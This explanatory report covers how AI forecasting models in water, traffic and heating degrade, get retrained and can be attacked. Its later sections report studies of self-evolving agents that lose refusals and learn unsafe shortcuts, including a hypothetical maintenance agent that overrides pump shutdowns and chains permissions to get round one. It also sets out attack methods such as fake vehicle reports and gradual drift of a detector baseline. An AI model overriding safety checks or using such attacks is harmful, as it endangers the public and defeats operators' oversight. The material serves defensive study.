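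*Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) uses "covariate shift" for a change in P(x) alone and "concept shift" for a change in P(y|x) alone, though it notes that the terms vary across works.

How long a change in the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts goes unnoticed depends on how soon the outcome is known. A utility measures the flow out of its tanks every day, so it can check its forecasts of that flow daily. A warning that a generator will fail within 30 days can take the full 30 days to check, and if staff replace the suspect part in the meantime, they never learn whether the generator would have failed.

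Some inputs can reveal a change earlier. *Univariate Long-Term Municipal Water Demand Forecasting* (2021) describes a model for Edmonton, Canada, whose inputs include recent consumption, the weather and the date. Even without retraining, such a model can partly adjust to a new tariff, because lower use yesterday lowers today's forecast. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives an example from travel. A model has learned that 60% of guests book at least 30 days ahead, but the share then falls to 40%. If 600 guests have booked by 30 days ahead, the model would forecast 1,000 guests when 1,500 are coming. The final count would reveal the mistake too late, but a record of how far ahead people book would show the change at once.

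*Towards Continuous Power Forecasting* (2026) found signs that the relation between weather and power had changed in data from 95 power entities. One network was trained to reproduce the weather inputs, so its error would rise if they became unfamiliar. That error stayed at about 0.003 from one period to the next, while the error of the power forecasts rose from 0.041 to 0.142. Someone monitoring only the weather data would have missed the problem.

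### Large changes in the inputs can be harmless

Monitoring the inputs can also raise false alarms. *Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) tested two frozen general-purpose forecasting models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, on data from 1,248 traffic sensors. For each of three datasets, it compared weekdays with weekends, peak hours with quiet hours, and most sensors with those in one separate area. In seven of the nine comparisons, the models did as well or better under the changed conditions.

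They also scored each change by how far the raw readings had moved. In one dataset, weekends had the lowest score of the three changes, yet they raised forecast error by up to 29%. This happened because both models rescale recent readings by their own average and spread before forecasting. If every reading rises by 100 cars, the forecast also rises by 100 and the error stays the same, even though the readings have moved by 100. A change in the daily pattern can raise the error more while moving the readings less. The mathematical argument covers only models that rescale their inputs this way, so a city using another kind of model couldn't assume that a large change is harmless.

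Better inputs don't always help. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) reports that every model tested missed the abrupt start of the heating season, including those given the recorded temperature. Temperature doesn't fully determine when households switch on their heaters.

Designers can reduce the problem by choosing inputs that change little. In *Predicting Delayed Train Trajectories on the Dutch Railway Network* (2026), the weather inputs changed significantly in nearly 85% of the comparisons between periods, while the core operational and network inputs stayed stable in over 93%. The main models showed no loss of accuracy over time when they used only the layout of the network. But a railway's layout can't indicate that a storm is coming, so designers who use only stable inputs may leave out some useful information.

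### How much models lose as they age

The best-known study of model ageing is now four years old. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, used 32 datasets on weather, hospital waits, flight delays and share prices, and four common types of model. They ran 20,000 simulated deployments. Each one trained a model on a year of data up to a random date and tested it on data from some time later. The measure was

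relative error = (mean squared error at the later date) / (mean squared error at training).

A value of 2 means the squared error has doubled. Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, even though they had picked datasets with no abrupt changes and models that were accurate at the start. The 91% includes gradual losses, so the models that degraded did not necessarily become useless.

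Sudden failures were the most worrying for an operator. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then broke down, while a linear model stayed accurate throughout. In other cases the typical error stayed moderate but the spread of errors widened, which a monthly average could hide.

A frozen model's expected error depends only on the model and the data it receives, so it can't rise unless something about the data changes. This conflicts with Vela and colleagues' conclusion that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which changes in the data can trigger but not entirely explain, though they are right that the choice of model matters. A change in the data can be too slight to notice on a chart, so a forecast may stop working even while demand looks steady.

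Later work measured ageing in city services directly. *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Spatiotemporal Model in Urban Scenario* (2024) tested models on later years of data about traffic, pedestrians, bike-sharing and other services, and found that most did worse than a simple neural network. Yin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From XXLTraffic to EvoXXLTraffic*, went further back, with Californian traffic records that span up to 27 years. For one district they compared several policies over 2002 to 2025:

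| Policy | Average error (vehicles per sensor per 5 minutes) |
|---|---|
| Train once, in 2002, and freeze | 42.1 |
| Repeat the last reading, with no model | 27.7 |
| Train a new model every year | 22.1 |
| Keep one model and continue its training every year | 21.4 |

The frozen model did worse than no model and ranked last of the seven methods that Yin and colleagues ran in all nine districts. However, only about 16% of the possible test readings from 2002 were usable, so the first model may have been poor from the start. Also, few cities would leave a model unchanged for 24 years.

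A test on heating in Munich covers a more realistic period. In *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting*, Spoek, Ben Hicham and colleagues (2026) trained eight forecasters on data from 2020, then froze one copy of each and retrained another whenever a detector signalled a change. Retraining reduced the average error by 4.4% in 2021 and by 18.4% in 2024.

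The frozen models' average error rose only slightly, from 19.96% in 2021 to 20.69% in 2024, while the retrained models' error fell from 19.09% to 16.89%. Some years may have been more difficult than others, so these figures don't separate the effect of ageing from the benefit of extra data. Even so, an operator who watched only the frozen model would have seen little sign of how much accuracy it was missing.

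Retraining reduced the error of one tree-based model from 30.03% to 19.31% over the four years, but two of the eight forecasters got worse when retrained.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

So far the city has changed by itself. Some forecasts also change the city, because people act on them. Suppose that a route-advice service forecasts the flow on a main road, in cars per minute, and that some drivers avoid the road when the forecast is high. Each week the service retrains its model, which here means replacing the forecast with the flow it has just measured. If drivers respond so that

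next flow = 80 − 0.6 × forecast,

a forecast of 55 produces a flow of 47. A forecast of 47 then produces 51.8, and the figures close in on 50, where forecast and flow agree. If drivers respond twice as strongly, so that

next flow = 110 − 1.2 × forecast,

the forecast that would match the flow is again 50, but retraining moves further away from it every week.

| Week | Forecast, weaker response | Forecast, stronger response | Stronger response, forecast moved only halfway |
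|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 2 | 47 | 44 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 51.8 | 57.2 | 50.1 |
| 4 | 48.9 | 41.4 | 50.0 |
| 5 | 50.6 | 60.4 | 50.0 |

The distance from 50 shrinks by a factor of 0.6 each week in one case and grows by a factor of 1.2 in the other. If it kept growing at that rate, the 13th retraining would produce a negative flow, so the formula must stop holding before then. On a real road, the swings would probably level off, with most drivers taking one route one week and the other route the next. Each forecast would be wrong, and the service itself would cause the congestion.

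*Performative Prediction* (2020) studies such feedback in general. Let θ be the model and D(θ) the distribution of data that results when people act on its predictions. Each retraining picks the model that fits the data from the previous one. A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it already fits the data it brings about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, states the condition under which repeated retraining is sure to settle at a single stable point:

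ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity, ε, is how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model. The loss is the penalty for error that training minimises. γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes with the data or the model. For a single forecast scored by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. The weaker response (ε = 0.6) meets this condition, but the stronger one (ε = 1.2) doesn't.

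A system that fails the condition may still settle, but this is no longer guaranteed. In the last column of the table, the service moves its forecast only halfway towards the measured flow, and the swings disappear. This works because drivers avoid roads that are forecast to be busy, so a higher forecast reduces the flow. Small steps don't help when a higher forecast increases what it predicts. If a forecast of high water demand leads residents to fill their baths, and next demand = −10 + 1.2 × forecast, a start at 55 leads to 56 and then 57.2, and moving halfway only slows the climb. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that, once ε reaches γ/β, gradual updating can fail to settle whatever the step sizes.

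Meeting the condition isn't always reassuring either. The guarantee requires a loss with a single well-defined minimum, which neural networks usually don't have, and a system that does settle can settle on a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which retraining reliably settles on the worst model, as measured by the score it is supposed to minimise. In the traffic example, the forecast is accurate once it settles, but if the main road starts to jam at 45 cars a minute, the road stays jammed.

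Drivers who ignore the advice make the system more stable. Suppose that half the drivers never look at it and would alone give a steady flow of 50, while the other half respond strongly. The combined flow is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (110 − 1.2 × forecast), which equals 80 − 0.6 × forecast, the stable case. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that this holds more generally, since outside influences on the data weaken the feedback and make the condition for stability easier to meet. Those influences can also move the stable point. If a road closure elsewhere raises the steady flow from 50 to 60, the stable point rises from 50 to about 53. The service could also become unstable if more drivers started following its advice, even with no change to its software.

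These results show how advice could make traffic swing, but not how often it does. Feedback can also help. In *Prediction feedback in intelligent traffic systems*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2009) simulated drivers who choose between two routes after reading a display. Displaying predictions distributed the traffic more efficiently than displaying any of three other kinds of information.

### Forgetting rare emergencies

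Retraining on recent data fits a model to recent conditions, which are mostly ordinary. Suppose a water-demand model adds 40 litres per second whenever the fire service reports a large fire, because crews will draw on the hydrants. If the utility trains a new model from scratch on three months of data without such a fire, the new model will add nothing when the next one is reported.

If the utility keeps training the old model instead, the skill may fade slowly. Many training methods shrink every weight a little at each update unless the data offset the shrinkage. At 1% a week, the 40 litres would fall to about 24 after a year without a fire (40 × 0.99⁵² ≈ 23.7). A neural network can lose the skill faster because it uses the same weights for ordinary days and emergencies, so changing them for one affects the other. Researchers call a severe loss catastrophic forgetting.

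An average error can easily hide a loss of safety after retraining. Suppose large fires occupy 20 of the year's 8,760 hours, and retraining reduces the model's error by 0.5 litres per second in ordinary hours but increases it by 40 litres per second during those fires. The average error still falls by about 0.41 litres per second, so the utility would record an improvement. Testing the model separately on past fires would reveal the larger error.

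Studies disagree about how much forecasting models forget. *Foundation vs. Specialized Models* (2025) trained models on several energy datasets in turn and found clear catastrophic forgetting in all of them. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay* (2025) found almost none in electricity forecasting, and later training sometimes even improved forecasts for earlier periods. This is probably because its successive batches of data were similar, so learning from new data didn't conflict with what the model had already learned. Floods and large fires differ a lot from an ordinary week, which suggests that the first result is the safer guide for emergencies, though neither study tested them.

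Updating a model on only part of a network can also make it less accurate overall. When Yin and colleagues continued training a traffic model only on data from newly added sensors, its error on those sensors was about 1% lower than if they had used all the sensors, but its error across the whole district was 11% higher. Part of the district-wide increase may come from not learning recent changes at the older sensors, rather than from forgetting earlier patterns there.

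One remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples into each new round of training. A utility could keep every recorded fire and flood in the training set, however old. Some of those records will be out of date because the pipes and the population have changed, but they are still useful for roughly estimating hydrant demand.

### When to freeze and when to update

Vela and colleagues describe retraining a model and not retraining it as "two evils". A model that isn't retrained is still a risk because its outdated forecasts can leave tanks short or supply heat at the wrong hours. CISA and ASD's ACSC list reduced safety among the effects of drift in operational technology. They also note that an operator's own changes to a process can cause drift, so replacing a pump may make a model outdated immediately.

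*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* proposes retraining when the expected cost of stale forecasts exceeds the cost of changing the model. Suppose a utility estimates a 30% chance that a tariff has changed demand, in which case stale forecasts would cost it $20,000 before the next planned update. The expected cost of keeping the old model is $6,000, so if an update costs $5,000, the utility should update. But if there is also a 1% chance that the new model has lost what the old one learned about hydrants, causing a $500,000 loss, the expected cost of updating doubles to $10,000. The utility should then keep the old model until it has tested the new one for this failure. These probabilities are hard to estimate, especially the small ones, but the calculation shows why a modest gain in everyday accuracy may not justify an untested update.

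Leaving a model unchanged is usually riskier than retraining it when a change is lasting, outcomes are known quickly and the model's errors matter about equally from day to day. The traffic and heating forecasts meet these conditions. Even then, retraining more often isn't necessarily better. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) studied one company's forecasts of its computing needs and found that retraining only after a detected change mostly gave similar accuracy to retraining every month.

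Updating a model is riskier than leaving it alone when rare events matter most, when forecasts influence the behaviour that produces the next data, or when the change is too recent to have left much data. *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026) notes that in extreme events useful examples are scarce, measured outcomes may arrive late and rapid updates can be unstable. A model that retrains itself during a flood could fit a few hours of faulty sensor readings. Waiting for more data doesn't solve the problem by itself, because, as *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) points out, standard detectors signal a change without indicating how much new data reliable retraining needs. Each update also gives an attacker who can tamper with the new data a chance to influence the model.

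Operators can avoid retraining the whole model. *EvoST* (2026) keeps a traffic forecaster's shared weights fixed, updates only the parts that identify individual sensors, and corrects each sensor's forecasts as measured flows arrive. In Munich, Spoek and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models with frozen weights that use the previous 12 weeks of data for each forecast. The better one had an error of 12.5% in 2024, compared with 14.6% for the best model trained for the network. Those tests assumed perfect weather forecasts, which are not available in practice.

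A model with fixed weights can't lose its hydrant response through retraining, but if it reads only the last 12 weeks of data, it may never have had one. The utility could cover that gap by adding the 40 litres per second through a written rule outside the model, where retraining can't erase it, and letting the model follow the tariff and the weather.

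## What happens when AI agents change their own memory, tools or code?

Retraining changes a model's weights, usually on a planned date. An AI agent can also change itself while it works, by saving a note or writing a small program to reuse. Researchers have tested such agents since 2025, and most became less safe as they gathered experience. In some studies, this happened even when all of the experience was harmless.

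### How an agent changes itself

A self-evolving agent works in a loop. It receives a task, acts through its tools, records what it did and collects feedback from a user, its surroundings or its own review. It then turns the record into something it can keep, such as a written lesson, a tool, a new instruction to itself or a change to the model's weights. When a similar task comes in, it retrieves what it kept and acts on it.

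Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe the agent's state θ as four parts: model, memory, tools and workflow (the order of steps, or the way several agents divide the work). After each task,

θ(t+1) = U(θ(t), τ(t), r(t)),

where τ(t) is the record of actions, r(t) is the feedback and U is the update rule. Designers normally choose U to raise the agent's score over many tasks. If the score leaves safety out, nothing in the loop protects it.

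*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a survey by Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), uses a narrower definition. It counts an agent as self-evolving only if feedback steers its changes, the changes outlast the session, and the agent makes them without a person approving each step. An agent that simply stores every conversation does not meet the first condition. A utility should still monitor the stored conversations, because they can alter the agent's later answers.

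### A shortcut at a pumping station

Imagine a water utility whose maintenance agent can read alarms, restart pumps and override some automatic shutdowns. (The joint guidance places agents on office networks, so this utility has gone further than that.)

1. One night a pump shuts down because a gauge shows low pressure at its inlet. A technician on site finds the supply tank full and tells the agent that the gauge is broken. The agent overrides the shutdown and restarts the pump, and water flows again within three minutes.
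2. The agent records a quick, successful repair and saves a lesson: "Low inlet pressure: override and restart." The lesson leaves out the technician and the full tank.
3. The utility's gauges are old, and nine in ten of these alarms are false. The chance that the next five uses of the shortcut all work is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the lesson may well build up a good record.
4. At another station the tank really is empty. The agent overrides the shutdown, the pump runs dry and breaks, and the district it serves loses its water.

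Nobody attacked the utility, although an attacker could plant a lesson like this on purpose. The model's weights never changed either.

The score can make matters worse. If it counts alarms cleared within ten minutes, the override scores well even at the second station, because the pump starts before it fails. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this effect as the average risk of the changes a system keeps minus the average risk of the changes it considered. In the paper's example, two equally weighted proposals lead to harmful actions 10% and 30% of the time, an average of 20%. Always keeping the second adds ten percentage points of risk through selection alone. At the utility, "override and restart" would always beat "send someone to look at the tank" because it is faster.

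### The misevolution experiments of 2025

Shao and colleagues use "misevolution" to mean self-evolution in an unintended and harmful direction. They tested all four parts of the agent, mostly on standard sets of test tasks called benchmarks. Many of the tasks were harmful requests that a safe agent should refuse.

| What changed | What the test measured | Before | After | After a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
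| Model | Safe responses, one 7-billion-parameter model | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful coding requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory | Unsafe responses in service and advice cases, average | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful coding requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

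For the model route, the team examined models that train on tasks they set themselves. In one method, a single model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them. Every model tested gave fewer safe responses after such training, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. In two models tracked over 200 training steps, safety declined gradually. After training on its own failures, a separate computer-use agent carried out harmful instructions it used to refuse and clicked on phishing sites it used to avoid.

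The first memory test used a coding agent built on a large model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and summarised its strategies. When given those summaries, it refused only 54.4% of harmful requests.

The second memory test gave seven models a history of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine or finance, then a new case in which the habit that had worked before was wrong. One medical agent reassured a patient with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Without a memory, none of the models gave an unsafe response. GPT-5 did best and Gemini 2.5 Pro worst, so capable models don't necessarily resist misleading memories. Because the researchers wrote the histories by hand, the 71.8% figure measures how a misleading memory affects an agent, not how often an agent would write one itself.

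In a smaller simulation that comes closer to answering that question, a customer-service agent built its own memory over 100 rounds, and the team gave it ten test questions after every ten rounds. The agent stayed safe until round 60, and then its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. As with the pump, one success led to a rule that was too general. The earlier tests gave no warning of the collapse, which is a problem for monitoring.

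The team tested tools with 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair might lead the agent to write a tool, such as a program that unpacks archive files. The second made it risky to use such a tool carelessly, for example because the archive might contain a file path designed to reach the computer's password list. Agents built on eight models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks on average, with a range of 56% to 76%. This figure doesn't measure an increase, so part of it may be ordinary bad code that a model would write with or without a tool library. The team also made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in popular software projects, and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most careful of six models refused 7.28% of them. A prompt that told it to assess safety first raised this to 69.0%.

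In the workflow test, a system rearranged its own steps to score better on coding problems. After 20 rounds, the best arrangement produced three independent answers and combined them. The combining step tended to choose the most detailed answer, so this harmless-looking arrangement could respond to a harmful request with the most harmful of the three.

None of the tested repairs restored the original level of safety in cases where that level was known. But the repairs were light, and most added only a sentence or two to the agent's instructions, such as a reminder to treat memories as references and not as rules.

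### Harmless experience and harmful experience

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how harmless experience alone affects agents' safety. Agents built on seven models collected lessons only from ordinary tasks, on simulated websites and in a simulated household, and then received harmful requests. Unsafe behaviour rose in every model. Agents using GPT-4o carried out 29.0% of harmful household instructions, up from 21.2%, and those using DeepSeek-V3.2 carried out 36.4%, up from 24.5%.

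A longer prompt can also change how a model behaves, so Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing the retrieved lessons with extra instructions of the same length. On one set of web tasks, GPT-4o complied with 37% of harmful requests without lessons, 51% with them and 38% with the replacement text. The content of the lessons, rather than their length, evidently caused the increase. The lessons mostly describe how to complete tasks and rarely when to stop, and retrieving more of them at once made GPT-4o less safe.

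Part of the increase occurred because the agents got better at completing tasks. Zhao and colleagues examined the cases that turned from safe to unsafe in the household tests. Between 18% and 39% of them, depending on the model, changed mainly because the lessons had corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it finish a task it had previously failed. Some earlier runs had therefore counted as safe only because the agent failed to complete the task.

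Lessons from refused requests limited the unsafe behaviour, but the agents also did worse on harmless tasks. A maintenance agent with the same problem might leave a working pump switched off, which would also cut the supply.

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents a mix of nine malicious and nine harmless tasks and let them save what they learned as skills (written procedures). They then tested the skills on three new harmless tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, 19 later retrieved them, and 15 caused harm in the new tasks. When the team replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average share of new tasks in which agents caused harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

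This appears to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found that harmless experience was enough to reduce safety. But the two studies ended with different tests. Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents would carry out bad requests, and harmless lessons made them more willing to do so. Mao and colleagues measured harm in ordinary work, which came mostly from bad lessons, although two combinations they examined more closely still caused harm in 16.0% of new tasks without having seen any malicious ones. The pump shortcut falls between a harmless lesson and a bad one, because it was right on the night the agent saved it but wrong as a general rule.

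All of the measurements in these studies come from software benchmarks and simulations, not from an operating utility or a city, and in many of them another AI model judged whether a response was safe. The simulated household is the closest to physical infrastructure. Several teams found that agents can become less safe this way, using different models and methods, so the evidence that it can happen is good. But the results are a poor guide to how often it would happen at a utility, where the tasks are narrower, the agent may have fewer tools and an engineer may notice the problem.

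### Do agents ever give up what they have learned?

Lin and colleagues claim that agents almost never voluntarily give up a capability once they have acquired it, a pattern they call the capability ratchet. They write that a dangerous tool that proves useful "persists across all subsequent generations".

The word "voluntarily" limits the claim considerably, because the operator can remove things that the agent would keep. The ratchet is also a more accurate description of what an untended agent stores than of what it can do, because the agent can lose abilities while its library grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how an untended library fills with conflicting and outdated skills, until the agent may pick an obsolete skill over a better one. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) tested self-evolving systems on the board game Gomoku and found three that showed the usual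 signs of progress without having formed a capability. The computer-use agent in the 2025 experiments lost its ability to refuse.

Rolling notes and tools back to an earlier version is straightforward if somebody has kept that version. *AgentEvolver* (2026) describes an agent that archives every version of each component and records separately which versions are in use, so an operator could withdraw a skill by changing that record. By contrast, Lin and colleagues report that Hermes, a popular open-source agent framework, passes approved skills on to other agents without version-controlled rollback, a design choice that makes the changes hard to undo.

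Changes to a model's weights are harder to undo. Lin and colleagues say that nobody can roll them back precisely, which is true in the sense that a utility can't remove one bad lesson and keep the others. If it kept last month's weights, it can restore them exactly, but it then loses everything the model has learned since.

A utility could also give each stored lesson an expiry date. None of these studies tests expiry by age, but in the pump example it might not remove the shortcut in time. Suppose the low-pressure alarm comes once a month. If lessons expire 90 days after their last use, the shortcut never expires. If they expire 90 days after the agent saves them, the agent can still use the shortcut three times. With one alarm in ten genuine, the chance of running a pump dry at least once is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Expiry would also delete useful lessons about rare events, such as what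 to do in a flood.

Mao and colleagues tested a related system, SafeEvolve, which deletes or narrows unsafe steps when an agent saves a skill and retires skills later linked to harm. A variant called SafeEvolve-UP replaces a skill only if the repaired version still works on ordinary tasks, and puts doubtful skills into a reversible quarantine. SecureClaw is an existing tool that applies fixed security rules. The figures are averages for one agent with two learning methods.

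| Treatment of the skills | New tasks with harm | Ordinary work completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve's controls, judging usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve without retirement | 5.3% | 60.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |

Each percentage is based on 150 tasks, so the difference between 4.0% and 5.3% is two tasks. Retiring skills halved the rate at which the agent retrieved unsafe ones, but it prevented little additional harm and lowered the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks by 20 percentage points. Mao and colleagues emphasise how much usefulness SafeEvolve-UP preserves, yet SecureClaw did slightly better on both measures. Judging skills by usefulness alone removed more than half of the harm, perhaps because many unsafe skills weren't very useful. This is fairly good news for operators,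 since even a simple way of removing skills seems to limit the harm that builds up.

### Can unsafe behaviour be removed completely?

Lin and colleagues also claim that unsafe emergent behaviour, which arises as a system evolves without anyone designing it, can't be wholly removed. The partial repairs in the 2025 experiments fit this claim, but Zhao and colleagues' control experiment fits it less well. When they removed the lessons, unsafe behaviour returned to within about four percentage points of its starting level in every model they tested this way. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in the household, it rose from 24.5% to 32.3%, then fell back to 24.5%.

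However, the starting level was well above zero. Deleting the lessons removed what self-evolution had added but left whatever was unsafe in the underlying model. The control also didn't cover changed weights or lessons the agent had already copied into other skills. The claim is therefore plausible for agents that retrain themselves but too strong for those that only keep notes.

A utility may not need to remove the behaviour if it can prevent the action. With a restricted tool library, the agent can use only tools that the utility has checked and can't write new ones. If no tool overrides a shutdown, the pump shortcut can stay in memory for years without having any effect. But the utility also loses the three-minute repair and has to send a technician to each station with a false alarm.

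The tool experiments by Shao and colleagues suggest a limit to this protection. The agent's work went wrong in 65.5% of tasks. In 34.5% of all tasks the tool itself was faulty, and in another 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, usually by skipping a check. A library of approved tools would address the faulty tools but could miss the unsafe use of sound ones. For instance, the pump agent might have permission to restart a pump and to change an alarm threshold. Each permission is reasonable by itself, but the agent could use them together to get round the shutdown by lowering the threshold before restarting.

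Keeping a bad lesson out of an agent's memory is easier than finding it later. Lin and colleagues compared two frameworks and found that Hermes stored all 40 malicious test payloads as skills, while OpenClaw held all 40 in a queue for a user to approve. The queue works as a barrier, but the test did not show how many of the payloads a busy user would have approved. The result also seems inconsistent with the survey's rating of 17 of the 25 parts of its threat map as having no effective defence.

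### Recovery after a harmful change has spread

Unlike most of these researchers, Gong and colleagues discuss critical infrastructure directly, though briefly and without measurements. They warn that a control policy that keeps adapting may improve everyday performance while gradually weakening its safety margins for rare events. For example, an electricity-grid controller tuned to typical loads could become worse at handling the sudden loss of a line or generator. They recommend testing every version of the controller on the same set of emergencies and comparing voltage and frequency violations, cascading failures and the amount of load it disconnects. A city could run these tests in a simulator before using a new version on the grid.

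They point out that restoring the old controller doesn't by itself stabilise the grid or reverse a cascade that has already begun. In a water system, deleting the shortcut likewise doesn't refill an empty tank or mend a broken pump. The utility would have to take the agent off the controls and switch the stations to their fallback before working on the software.

The software is also hard to fix, because the lesson may have spread. By the time the pump breaks, the agent may have copied the shortcut into a general restart procedure, engineers may have trained a new model on its logs, and a second utility may have imported its skills. Deleting the original note changes none of these. Gong and colleagues propose recording which skill, model or dataset came from which, so that an operator can trace everything derived from a bad source, quarantine it and test it again. The record should separate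 descendants that passed a test from those that nobody has tested. If it has gaps, the operator can't be sure of having found every descendant. Deleting every descendant would be simpler, but it could also remove much useful work.

They also describe an experiment that would test recovery properly. Researchers save a copy of the system, introduce a harmful input and let the system keep learning. They then remove the input, keep everything the system has learned, and measure how much harm remains. After a repair or rollback, they let the system keep learning and check whether the problem returns.

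The last step is easy to skip, and at the water utility it would probably matter most. An agent restored to last month's version still reads the same unreliable gauges, and the utility still scores it on how fast it clears alarms. It may save the same shortcut within weeks unless the utility replaces the gauges, changes the scoring or removes the override.

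## How can attackers exploit a system that learns?

An attacker could deliberately teach the maintenance agent the shortcut that it learned by accident. This section is about attacks like that, in which the learning system is the target. Attackers can also use AI as a tool for an ordinary break-in, even at a utility that has no AI of its own. *AI in the Breach*, an account by the industrial-security company Dragos, reports that in January 2026 an intruder in the office network of the water utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, used the AI model Claude to look for a way into the utility's OT and failed.

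### Four routes into a learning system

An agent's program f computes its action, a = f(x, m; w), from the readings x, the memory m and the weights w, and an attacker can tamper with any of the four.

| Route | What the attacker changes | Example at a water utility | What remains when the attacker stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sensor inputs | The readings, x | A gauge reports a full tank that is nearly empty | Nothing in the model |
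| Poisoned training data | The weights, w, through the data that set them | Weeks of false readings teach a detector that a leak is normal | The changed weights |
| False memory or documents | The memory, m | An altered manual tells the agent to override an alarm | The entry, and any copies of it |
| Compromised supplier | The program or weights, f or w | An update contains a hidden fault | The faulty model, at every customer that installed it |

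Attackers can feed false readings or a tampered update even to a controller with frozen weights and no memory. If the system learns online, they may also be able to poison the data it learns from during operation, or plant false memories if it is an agent that keeps notes.

### Cars that lie to traffic signals

Some learned signal controllers count cars from radio messages that the cars send. This saves the cost of detectors, but a car can send false messages.

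*Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (Qu, Tang and Ma, 2021) simulates 493 vehicles on Monaco's street network, with learned signal control at 30 junctions. Thirty of the vehicles worked together. They had no information about how the signals made decisions, but each could report itself as up to ten vehicles, and over about 3,000 simulated runs they learned when to exaggerate.

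The colluders' average wait fell from 15.3 seconds to 1.15, while everyone else's rose from 25.3 seconds to 40.9. Cars that always claimed to be ten vehicles waited only 1.95 seconds, so most of the colluders' gain required no learning.

Qu and colleagues suggest updating the signals' policy often, since attackers would then have to learn it again, which might take a year or more on real roads. But an attacker whose car always claims to be ten cars has nothing to relearn, and each update trained on new traffic data gives attackers another chance to poison the policy. Their other suggestion, stricter certificates that would stop one car from posing as several, seems more useful because it would block the false claims directly.

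*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) tests how much an attacker needs to know. It simulates one junction in Cologne, where a trained controller that no longer learns relies on reported queues. The attacker can only exaggerate the queue on one approach, by up to ten cars per lane in this test.

| Attacker's knowledge and method | Average wait |
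|---|---|
| No attack | 5.3 s |
| Knows nothing, adds a random number of cars | 9.8 s |
| Sees one approach and the lights, trains an imitation of the controller | 15.4 s |
| Sees every approach and the lights, trains an imitation | 16.7 s |
| Has the controller's weights | 17.0 s |
| Knows nothing, always adds the maximum | 17.5 s |

The figure for an attacker who has the model's weights comes from a separate set of runs, in which the one-approach attack reached 16.4 seconds. The four strongest attacks differed little in effect, so keeping the model secret would have done very little to protect the junction, and the certificates used to authenticate messages matter more.

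With up to 20 false cars per lane, the one-approach attack raised the average wait to 27.2 seconds, still below the 38.9 seconds under fixed-time signals in the same simulation. Switching to that fixed plan at the first sign of false reports would have made the average driver worse off, although a better-tuned plan might have done well enough. The attack did not affect all drivers equally. With ten false cars per lane, the wait fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds on the attacker's approach but rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds on the others.

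The harm here is lost time, because this controller too can choose only among compatible greens, whatever queues the cars report.

Saleh and colleagues propose checking whether reported queues are physically plausible, but they haven't yet tested any defence. A limit on how fast a queue can grow would catch 20 fake cars that appear within ten seconds, but could miss 20 that appear over a minute. Attackers would find it harder to fool a count of cars crossing the stop line, because fake cars never leave the queue. However, the city would then need the detectors it had hoped to save money on.

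### How a detector learns to accept an attack

False sensor readings can keep a system that learns from them wrong long after the sensor is accurate again, whereas they affect a model that has stopped learning only while they last. This lasting error is a particular problem for anomaly detectors, which learn what is normal and raise an alarm at anything else.

Suppose that a tank's level gauge normally reads 50. An attacker wants it to read 70, so that the pumps stop filling the tank and it runs dry. The detector accepts a reading x if it lies within 5 units of a baseline b, then moves the baseline 1% of the way towards it:

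new b = b + 0.01 × (x − b), if x is within 5 of b.

A sudden reading of 70 is 20 units from the baseline and raises an alarm. But if the attacker always reports 5 units above the current baseline, the detector accepts every reading and the baseline rises by 0.05 each time. After 400 readings, the baseline has moved 20 units, which takes less than seven hours at one reading a minute.

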